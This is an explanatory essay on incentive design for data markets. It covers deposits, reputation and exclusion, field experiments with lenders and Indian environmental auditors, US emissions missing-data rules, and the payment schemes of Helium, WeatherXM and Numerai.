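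In *Incentive Mechanism for Improving Task Completion Quality in Mobile Crowdsensing* (2023), the platform pays sellers part of the reward for data below its standard and the rest once they send better data. The scheme relies on people's reluctance to abandon something they have already worked on. The platform alone judges quality, and it deliberately flatters sellers by telling anyone who beat fewer than half of the others that they beat about 58 per cent. The platform's utility more than doubled in simulations, but the model assumes that each second attempt is better than the first, so the simulations do not show whether real sellers would try harder.

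### Future business as a deposit

A seller who expects profitable work next season already has something to lose. Suppose the city buys every season, never again deals with an owner whom it catches, and the owner values a dollar next season at 90 cents today. Economists call 0.9 the discount factor. Honest work under the large contract earns a low-cost owner $40 a season, which is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = $400 in all, and $360 of that lies in the future. Inventing one season's file brings in $90 more than honest work. A cheat who meets a technician loses the $140 payment and the $360, so the visit rate has to be at least

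90/(140 + 360) = 18 per cent.

Without future business it was 64 per cent. With future business, even payment in advance becomes workable without a deposit, since a 25 per cent visit rate is enough.

A high-cost owner breaks even each season, so losing the city's business costs the owner nothing and the required rate stays at 95 per cent. To give this owner something to lose, the city has to pay more than the work costs. Adding $5.50 to both payments would let the city cut the rate to 67 per cent and save about $3 per owner, even after paying for the raise.

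Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, made this argument about firms and their customers. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality and that every customer hears at once about a firm that cheats. Even then, a firm whose price just covers its costs always gains by passing off poor goods as good ones, because the business it loses earned no profit. A firm therefore needs a price premium to stay honest. If r is the interest rate, it keeps its promises as long as one period's profit from cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times one period's profit from honest work. With a discount factor of 0.9, (1 + r)/r is ten.

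Klein and Leffler describe the premium as "protection money", and sensible customers in their model refuse offers that are too cheap to contain one. This is a problem for buyers who use reverse auctions, which hold down the profits that could keep sellers honest. Data buyers also need checks as well as a premium, because customers in the model discover poor quality by using the product, whereas a city could use invented readings for years without noticing.

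In their model, competition changes the form of the premium but does not remove it. Firms spend it on things such as signs and logos, which act as collateral because they become worthless if the firm loses its reputation. By the same reasoning, a sensor that works only with the city's system gives its owner a stronger reason to work honestly than one the owner could resell.

Shapiro and Stiglitz apply similar reasoning to wages. If shirking saves a worker effort worth e per unit of time and the firm catches shirkers at rate q, the worker makes the effort only when

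q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e,

where V_E is the value of having the job and V_U the value of being unemployed. If a dismissed worker could walk into an equally good job the same day, the two values would be equal and everybody would shirk. Firms therefore pay more than they need to attract workers, and the unemployment that results makes dismissal painful. MacLeod compares this solution with Klein and Leffler's and finds that neither is the most efficient in general. In many situations, performance pay and better law can raise total output.

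Zhang and van der Schaar build exclusion into a protocol for a crowdsourcing website. Buyers pay workers in advance, and each worker has a score that rises by one after a good report and falls by one after a bad one. A worker who gets a bad report at the lowest permitted score drops to zero and cannot work for a fixed number of periods. Buyers have no reason to lie in their reports because they have already paid.

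Longer exclusions deter more cheating. Suppose a task pays $5, the workers' discount factor is 0.8, reports are always right and one bad report leads to immediate exclusion. If the exclusion lasts one period, a worker stays honest as long as the task costs up to $2.22. The limit rises to $3.31 for three periods and $4 for permanent exclusion. But reports are sometimes wrong, and longer exclusions keep more good workers idle, so Zhang and van der Schaar choose the shortest exclusion that still deters cheating. They also prove that workers with the highest score have the least reason to work, since they get only a warning for a bad report.

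When buyers can refuse to pay, the protocol scores them too, and the price has to keep both sides honest. A higher price gives workers more to lose, but it also gives buyers more to gain by refusing to pay. In the simulations, a task is worth 10 to a buyer, who posts one about every four periods and has a discount factor of 0.5. With these numbers, even the threat of a permanent ban would keep a buyer honest only at prices up to 2.

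The city is a more patient buyer. Each low-cost owner's file is worth $350 to it and costs $140, so if it cheats an owner who then leaves, it loses $210 a season. It avoids that loss if it can find a replacement who has not heard about the rejected file. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) observe that promises no court enforces hold only if both parties find it worthwhile to keep them.

Economists disagree about how well reputation restrains buyers. Shapiro and Stiglitz doubt that it does much, because job applicants often don't know an employer's record and can't tell fair dismissals from unfair ones. Akerlof and Katz think most firms that rely on repeat business protect their reputations. They cite a survey of 43 Wisconsin companies, which often gave customers better terms than their contracts required. A city that buys from the same residents every year resembles those companies, while an anonymous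 buyer on an online marketplace is closer to Shapiro and Stiglitz's employer.

### Cheats who come back, and cheats who are leaving

The 18 per cent figure assumes that the city permanently excludes an owner caught cheating. For shorter exclusions, the table gives the lowest visit rate that keeps a low-cost owner honest under the large contract.

| Length of exclusion | City pays after the visit | City pays in advance |
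|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | no rate is enough |
| One season | 51% | no rate is enough |
| Three seasons | 38% | 92% |
| Permanent | 18% | 25% |

The first row also describes an owner who can sign up again at once under another name. Klein and Leffler rule this out by assuming that a cheating firm cannot restart in the same industry. A city that knows where each sensor stands might be able to enforce such a rule, but an online marketplace would struggle to. The marketplace could instead charge newcomers an entry fee. For a new name to cost as much as a permanent ban, the fee would have to equal the value of an account, $400 for a low-cost owner, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

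Rating formulas can also make cheating cheap for trusted sellers. *Rating Protocol Design for Extortion and Cooperation in the Crowdsourcing Contest Dilemma* (2017) points out that a rating summarises a person's past in very little information. A widely used score, which Luo, Kanhere and colleagues (2017) describe in *Sustainable Incentives for Mobile Crowdsensing*, is

(g − b)/(g + b + 2),

where g and b are the numbers of good and bad reports. They also describe a scheme that scales a seller's reward by reputation. If the city multiplied its $140 payment by this score, one bad report would cost a seller with eight good reports $23, but a seller with 98 good reports less than $3. A seller with more bad reports than good ones has a negative score and would do better to open a new account, which starts at zero.

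An owner who plans to move house after this season has no future business to lose, so the required rate returns to 64 per cent. If everyone knows when the programme will end, trade can collapse from the first season. Klein and Leffler explain that no premium is large enough in a known last period. The city expects invented files that season and doesn't buy, so the season before becomes the last in which it might buy, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season. An uncertain end does not have this effect. A one-in-ten chance each season that the city cancels the programme is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9 for an owner who otherwise values future money as much as present money. The owner who is about to move remains a problem because only that owner knows about the move. The city can protect itself by holding back some of every owner's pay until a final check.

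The city may also fail to carry out its threat of exclusion. Suppose it catches a low-cost owner cheating, and the owner promises to do better. If the city has no replacement, excluding the owner costs it $210 a season, and the owner wants to continue as well. Both sides therefore prefer forgiveness, and owners who expect it have little to fear. In Tan and colleagues' federated-learning contracts, the buyer can propose new terms after learning more about a seller's type, but the original terms stand unless both sides agree. This protects sellers from terms that would leave them worse off, but it doesn't prevent forgiveness, because both sides want it. A waiting list of other owners helps the city more, because it can then replace a cheat at little cost, as firms in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model can by hiring from the unemployed.

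### Deposits held by code

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold both parties' money and pay it out by fixed rules, so neither can refuse to pay. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose such a system for crowdsensing in *Incentive mechanism design via smart contract in blockchain-based edge-assisted crowdsensing*. Buyers and sellers submit deposits with their bids. The readings enter through an oracle, a service that brings outside information into the blockchain, and the program pays the seller once the system has validated the exchange.

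The program can enforce payment, but it relies on someone else to judge whether the readings are good. An oracle can accurately relay an invented number, and sensor networks that pay in tokens have the same problem. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous participants and confidential data make worthless submissions hard to deal with. Anonymity also makes it easier for a cheat to return under a new name.

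Labels are easier to judge than air readings. *Decentralized Crowdsourcing for Human Intelligence Tasks* uses golden questions, which a program can mark. The buyer has to commit to the answers before it sees the work, because otherwise it could change them to avoid paying.

### Numerai's staked predictions

Numerai, a hedge fund that combines outside participants' market predictions into one forecast called the Meta Model, can judge each prediction by later market results, so it does not need an inspector. Participants can stake a token called NMR on their predictions, locking it up until scoring ends. Numerai's *Staking* lists a current minimum stake of 0.1 NMR per round for its main tournament. People may submit predictions without staking, but those predictions have no weight in the Meta Model.

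Numerai scores each round over 60 days. For rounds that opened on or after 6 November 2026, it multiplies a participant's accuracy score by 8 and the score for what their prediction adds to the Meta Model by 32. The sum is the return on the stake, capped at a gain of 200 per cent or a loss of 100 per cent. A participant with scores of 0.01 and 0.005 gains 24 per cent, and one with scores of -0.01 and -0.005 loses 24 per cent.

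Numerai destroys the tokens that participants lose, so it can't profit by taking their stakes. But it pays the gains itself, so it could still save money by understating good scores. It calculates the scores on its own computers and posts a summary of gains and losses to the smart contract, which checks each claim against that summary. The contract can stop anyone from claiming more than Numerai posted, but it can't check whether Numerai scored the predictions correctly.

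According to Numerai, staking separates predictions made in good faith from noise. Participants stake on predictions they have already submitted, so the quality of those predictions is by then a hidden type, and someone who knows their model is guesswork has little reason to stake on it. The possible gain, which is proportional to the stake, also rewards the effort that went into the model.

The cap on losses weakens this. Suppose a worthless but erratic model is equally likely to earn a raw return of plus or minus 150 per cent. Its owner gains 150 per cent or loses 100 per cent, an average profit of 25 per cent. Under the earlier limit of 100 per cent in both directions, the average would have been zero. The new limits matter only if scores often swing this far.

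From 14 November, Numerai also planned to reduce gains, but not losses, for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. A model with no history would count as having changed completely and keep only about 0.025 per cent of any gain, so a participant could not escape a bad record by starting a new model.

A stake gives participants a reason to improve whatever Numerai measures, which may not be what it needs. *Changing scoring payouts again to MMC only*, an older post on Numerai's forum, explains that many participants with large stakes had persistently harmed the Meta Model. They lost hardly any tokens because they had chosen to be paid on a different score.

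### Who can afford a deposit

A participant who stakes 1 NMR in every round of Numerai's main tournament has 64 NMR tied up before the first round settles. That may suit people who trade for a hobby, but the city's owners would have to put up $650 to earn $140. Borrowing it for three months at 20 per cent a year would cost $32.50 in interest, most of a low-cost owner's $40 profit. High-cost owners would drop out unless the city raised their pay. The city would be selecting sellers for wealth rather than care, and might end up buying mainly from firms.

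Shapiro and Stiglitz note that deposits need to be largest where shirking is hardest to detect. They add that borrowing to pay the deposit does not solve the problem if the borrower can go bankrupt. Akerlof and Katz found that explicit deposits were so rare among employees that a newspaper reported it when the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants $250 to $1,000 for a course in 1986.

More frequent checks allow a smaller deposit. If the city pays after the visit and checks half the owners instead of a fifth, the deposit it needs falls from $510 to $120. The extra visits cost the city $9 per owner, while an owner who borrows at 20 per cent saves $19.50 in interest.

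## What have field experiments and working data markets shown?

If the city cut its payments and the readings got worse, the city would not know why. Careful owners might have left the programme, or the owners who stayed might have stopped calibrating. A price affects both who signs and how they work, so ordinary sales records cannot separate adverse selection from moral hazard. An experiment can separate them if it varies the terms people see before signing and then varies them again afterwards.

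### Changing the price after people sign

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, ran such an experiment on loans in South Africa. A borrower is in much the same position as a data seller, knowing something about the risk before signing and deciding afterwards how hard to try to repay. The lender, which typically charged 200 per cent a year, wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records. The experiment then went as follows:

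1. Each letter offered an interest rate that the researchers had chosen at random.
2. Customers who wanted a loan at that rate applied at a branch, where a loan officer approved or refused them without regard to the experimental rates.
3. After approval, a computer revealed the rate the customer would really pay. For 41 per cent it was lower than the rate in the letter.
4. Once the paperwork was complete, 47 per cent learned that they could keep their rate on any new loan for a year if they stayed in good standing.

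Some customers answered a letter offering a low rate, while others agreed to a high rate and then got the low one as a surprise. Both groups paid the same rate and had the same reasons to repay, so any difference in default between them must come from who chose to apply. The customers who got the surprise can also be compared with those who agreed to the high rate and kept it. The same offer attracted both groups, so any difference in default must come from what they did after signing. The promise about future loans gives another test of behaviour after signing, because borrowers heard about it last.

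A total of 4,348 people borrowed. The promise of cheap future loans had the clearest effect, cutting default by 13 to 21 per cent of its average level, depending on the measure. People repaid more reliably when the future discount was bigger. A lower rate on the current loan had a weaker effect, marginally significant on one measure of default. Customers who had accepted higher rates in the letter defaulted slightly more in every version of the analysis, but the difference was never statistically significant.

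So the lender's main problem was obedience, and the promise of future business reduced it, as it did for the city's low-cost owners. The lender was already using credit bureaus, collection agents and court summonses, so the promise worked in addition to ordinary penalties.

The evidence about hidden types is harder to interpret. Everyone who received a letter had repaid before, and first-time borrowers defaulted twice as often, so the lender had probably already screened out many bad risks. Karlan and Zinman point out that a high rate can attract both people with riskier prospects and people who already expect to make less effort. The experiment measures only the combined effect of the two, and the separate effects could even cancel out.

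A data buyer could copy the design. The city might offer some owners a $150 bonus for passing its test and others $200, then raise the bonus to $200 for half of those who had accepted $150. The surprise change has to favor the owners, since the city cannot worsen the terms after an owner signs. The city would also need technicians to inspect every group, because it cannot see which readings are false the way a lender can see whether a loan is repaid.

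### Auditors who sold convenient readings

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a package of remedies on environmental auditors, who sell measurements. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, sample the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

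Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Most of the plants were textile plants, so auditors were evidently skipping many of the measurements. The regulator needed true readings, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor and wanted readings below the legal limit. An auditor who satisfied the plant would therefore mislead the regulator. The regulator had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, but hardly anyone checked their work.

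The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without announcing their visits. Half of these repeat visits took place within ten days of the audit.
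- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with real pollution under both systems. The table gives the results first for dust from boiler chimneys, where "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit, and then for all pollutants together.

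| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of auditors' readings within the limit, compared with repeats, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the dust limit, but repeat readings showed that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though some auditors clearly continued to invent readings.

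Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. The difference across all firms was 15 points. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work rather than from attracting better auditors. The old system lacked an obedience constraint, because nothing in an auditor's pay made a true reading worth more than a false one.

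Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small and not significant. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Honest reports exposed these plants to the greatest risk of penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

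### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to skip it. And without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still not do the sampling.

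Pay for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new system, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began. There was no such jump at plants under the old system. This is consistent with the pay having an effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed at the turn of the year.

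Accuracy pay is probably not the whole explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and taking and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 rupees. The most an auditor could lose by being inaccurate was 17,500 rupees per audit, so an auditor who cared only about that year's fee would still have done better by inventing the readings. Auditors also reported more pollution in the first year, when accuracy did not affect their pay. They may have expected the researchers to drop them, or the regulator to strike them off, if the repeat readings showed that their reports were false.

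A 20 per cent check rate greatly reduced false reports without any fine, whereas the city's formula required a $510 fine at that rate. But the auditors were licensed firms whose livelihood depended on a certificate. A resident with a sensor on a balcony has much less to lose, which limits how far the result carries over to the city. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

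Under both systems, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit report each year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for this. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were the most likely not to file.

### Making missing data expensive

US power plants have to measure their own emissions continuously. Under the allowance system for sulphur dioxide, a plant that reports more pollution needs more permits, so a monitor that fails when emissions are high could save the plant money. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, a federal rule, removes much of this temptation by requiring the plant to fill each gap in its data with a number that becomes less favourable as its monitors become less reliable.

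| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | The higher of that average and the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | The higher of that average and the 95th percentile |
| 80% to 90% | The highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
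| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

Suppose a plant's valid readings ranged evenly from 100 to 300 parts per million, and its monitor showed 200 on either side of a 30-hour gap. With a record of 95 per cent or better, the plant must report 280 for every missing hour. With a record between 90 and 95 per cent, it reports 290, and between 80 and 90 per cent, it reports 300. Below 80 per cent, it might have to report 1,000, if that is the most it could emit.

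The government need not prove that anyone switched off the monitor on purpose. A missing hour is easy to verify and the penalty is automatic, so the buyer has no inspections to carry out or be tempted to skip. An honest plant whose monitor breaks down is penalized too, although plants with pollution-control equipment may report lower values if they can show that the equipment was working.

The rule leaves some room for cheating. A plant with a good record could hide a surge of several hours if its monitor failed at the right moment, since the rule would fill the gap using the hours before and after, when emissions were lower. If the plant did this often, its record would decline and the substitute values would rise. A plant expecting to emit 500 parts per million for a week would also gain from a breakdown until its record fell below 80 per cent. Because this is a regulation rather than an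 experiment, there is no comparison group for estimating how many breakdowns it prevents.

Penalising gaps can also give a plant more reason to invent readings, because an invented reading avoids the substitute value. The city would have the same problem if it paid nothing for missing readings, so it would also need to check the readings it receives.

### A network that paid for being there

Helium is a wireless network whose antennas, called hotspots, belong to thousands of private owners. It pays them in a digital token, HNT. The network was originally meant to connect small devices such as air-quality monitors, and for years it paid owners mainly for "proof of coverage". A hotspot sent out a radio signal, nearby hotspots confirmed that they had heard it, and the network took their reports as evidence that the hotspot was where its owner claimed and was covering the area.

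Providing coverage could pay well at first. Fortune (2022) reported that one owner made about $16,000 in a month in early 2021 from a hotspot in a high-rise building. The Helium Foundation, a nonprofit that supported the network, said a small number of owners had a "significant economic incentive" to collect tokens without providing useful coverage. Helium's *Denylist Beta* lists the methods they used, which included declaring a false location, sharing one antenna among several hotspots and using a cluster of devices to pass on signals.

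Sellers in this network vouched for one another, as in peer prediction, and could coordinate in a similar way. A group could receive a real signal by radio and forward it over the internet to distant partners, who would report that they had heard it too. The obedience constraint failed because a forged contact earned as much as a real one and cost almost nothing.

Helium responded with a denylist, a weekly list of hotspots that lost their coverage pay but could still earn from carrying data. By 2023, a hotspot could be listed if more than half its contacts passed through hills or other terrain that should have blocked them, if it only ever sent or only ever received signals, or if the strength of its contacts depended too little on distance.

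These tests also caught honest owners. Helium's *IOT Denylist Refinement* (2023) explains that a hotspot on a mountaintop has unusual contacts because of its position, and that one with a good antenna attracts cheats who want to replay its signals. An honest owner surrounded by cheats could look like one of them. Helium tried more sophisticated classifiers and concluded that the available data probably offered no good solution.

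Helium therefore planned to deny payment for individual suspicious contacts while keeping its list of denied hotspots. Wrongly rejecting one contact costs an honest owner much less than losing all coverage pay, so Helium could use stricter tests. But losing payment for a fake contact is a weak punishment. If the tests caught 80 per cent of fake contacts, an owner who could forge them for nothing would still gain on average from each attempt, unless the attempts also risked getting the whole hotspot denied. Helium reported that its earlier changes had cleared innocent hotspots and shut down clusters of cheats, but it gave no numbers.

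Helium had a similar problem when it bought data directly. It paid its mobile phone subscribers for data on where they used their phones, at one point reserving 20 per cent of the mobile network's new tokens for them. In *HIP 148*, a proposal to end the payments, madninja (2025) argued that people faking their locations had "polluted" the data and made extra work for those cleaning it. Fewer than 5 per cent of the records involved a phone connecting to a Helium hotspot. Records of where phone companies' customers used the network were a much better guide to where new hotspots should go.

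### Paying for use instead

Helium moved in stages towards paying for results. It first required some Wi-Fi hotspots to pass a verification test or lose their coverage pay. Then, according to Helium's *How does HIP-147 affect me as a deployer?*, the mobile network began paying for data traffic first and for coverage only out of what was left. Solana Compass, a site that follows the blockchain on which Helium runs, reports that token holders voted between 25 June and 2 July 2026 to end coverage pay. Di Dio, the network's new chief executive, supported this in *The Next Era of the Helium Network*, arguing that coverage pay still rewarded hotspots "for existing rather than for being useful".

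Paying for use makes a false location nearly worthless, because a hotspot in the wrong place carries no customers' traffic. But it can still encourage fake traffic. The denylist's abuses include "Data Credit farming", in which an owner generates traffic to earn tokens. This can be profitable whenever the network's reward exceeds the cost of sending the traffic. Di Dio acknowledged that Helium had been paying owners more than it received from phone companies, and the reform was meant to phase out that subsidy.

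On 24 June 2026, 114,267 of the 163,607 hotspots earning rewards on the device network (70 per cent) earned only coverage pay, according to *HIP 149 Passed* (2026) by HeliumGeek, a tracking service run outside the company. This figure does not measure fraud, since an honest hotspot in a village with no connected devices would also earn only coverage pay, but it shows how weakly the old payments had followed use.

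The remedy also made the individual rationality constraint harder to meet. Among hotspots that did carry device data that day, the median reward was less than a thousandth of a token, which gives an owner little reason to keep one running. In August, the network's advisory council recommended transferring the device network to another operator, or closing it if none came forward. The company behind Helium agreed and hoped to complete a transfer by the end of the year. Sellers may leave once payment by results shows that a buyer has been paying for something it does not need.

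Helium reasonably defends paying for coverage by arguing that it built its network before there were any customers, when nobody could have paid for traffic. A buyer in a new data market may likewise have to pay for readings before it can measure their value, which is when sellers can most easily invent them.

### Weather stations that have to prove where they are

WeatherXM pays owners of weather stations in tokens for the data they send. Its first payment rule, set out in WeatherXM's *Reward Mechanism*, scored each station by the number of hours in which it sent data, divided by 24. A station in a cupboard could earn the full amount as long as it stayed connected, so this was a contract for numbers, in the sense used in the city example.

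The next version multiplied a score for data quality by a score for location, and paid nothing if either score fell below a threshold. WeatherXM also says that its stations cryptographically sign their readings and satellite positions, so that a buyer can tell whether anyone has altered them, and that this prevents location faking. An owner can no longer type in plausible temperatures, which was the easiest hidden action. The remaining one is placing the station badly. A signature proves that a sensor measured 31 degrees, but the sensor may be next to an air-conditioning vent.

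WeatherXM's *General QoD Description (OBC-SQC, ISD, SPV)* describes the company's three main ways of catching this. The first flags values outside the sensor's range and strange patterns, such as a temperature change of more than 3 degrees in a minute or wind that stays at zero for hours. The second compares the sunlight a station records with the amount expected at that place and time of year, to find stations indoors or on enclosed balconies. WeatherXM acknowledges that this check detects only a small subset of badly placed stations. In the third, staff score photographs that owners take facing north, east, south and west.

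Since 18 February 2026, the photographs have affected pay. Under the rule in WeatherXM's *WIP-004*, which token holders approved with 99.8 per cent of the votes, the daily reward is

base reward × data quality × (0.5 + 0.5 × photo score).

A station with perfect data but no photographs earns half the base reward, and one with a photo score of 0.8 earns 90 per cent. Half the reward depends on the owner showing that the station stands in the open, so the contract now contains an obedience constraint for placement. Photographs take little effort, so the incentive to send them is strong, but it is weaker for owners whose photographs would reveal a bad site, because they still get half their pay if they send nothing. A photograph shows the station on only one day, so it does less to ensure that the owner cleans the rain gauge the following autumn.

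WeatherXM has not run a trial that could show how much each rule improved the data. One customer's use of the network's quality scores gives some indirect evidence that they are useful. The weather-data company meteoblue now drops stations that score too low, accepting fewer observations to get better ones, according to its *WeatherXM Station Data with Quality Filtering*. This protects meteoblue from bad stations, but it changes the owners' behaviour only because WeatherXM uses the same score to set their pay.

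### Work that a chatbot can do

People who answer surveys or label data for money have no sealed sensor to sign their work, so they can copy a question into a chatbot and paste back the reply. This is worse for a buyer than random clicking because the replies look careful.

Questions with known answers catch random clickers, but they may not catch workers who paste in a chatbot's replies. If the chatbot gives the expected answer as often as a careful person does, these workers pass just as often, and no bonus for passing can make careful work worthwhile.

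Comparing workers' answers does not help much either, because two people who use the same chatbot tend to agree. Asking a worker the same question twice also does little, because a chatbot can give the same answer both times.

How much this matters depends on what the buyer wanted. If a label has a right answer and the chatbot finds it, the data are sound, and the buyer has only paid a person's wage for work it could have given to the chatbot. If the buyer wanted to know what people prefer or believe, it has bought a chatbot's answers presented as people's, and it has no right answer to check them against.

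A survey company could adapt the method that worked in Gujarat by interviewing a random fifth of its respondents again in person, without a screen in front of them, and cutting the pay of those whose answers differ widely. Honest people change their minds too, so the company would have to tolerate some differences. The second interview would also cost far more than an online answer, and respondents, unlike the auditors, have no licence to lose.
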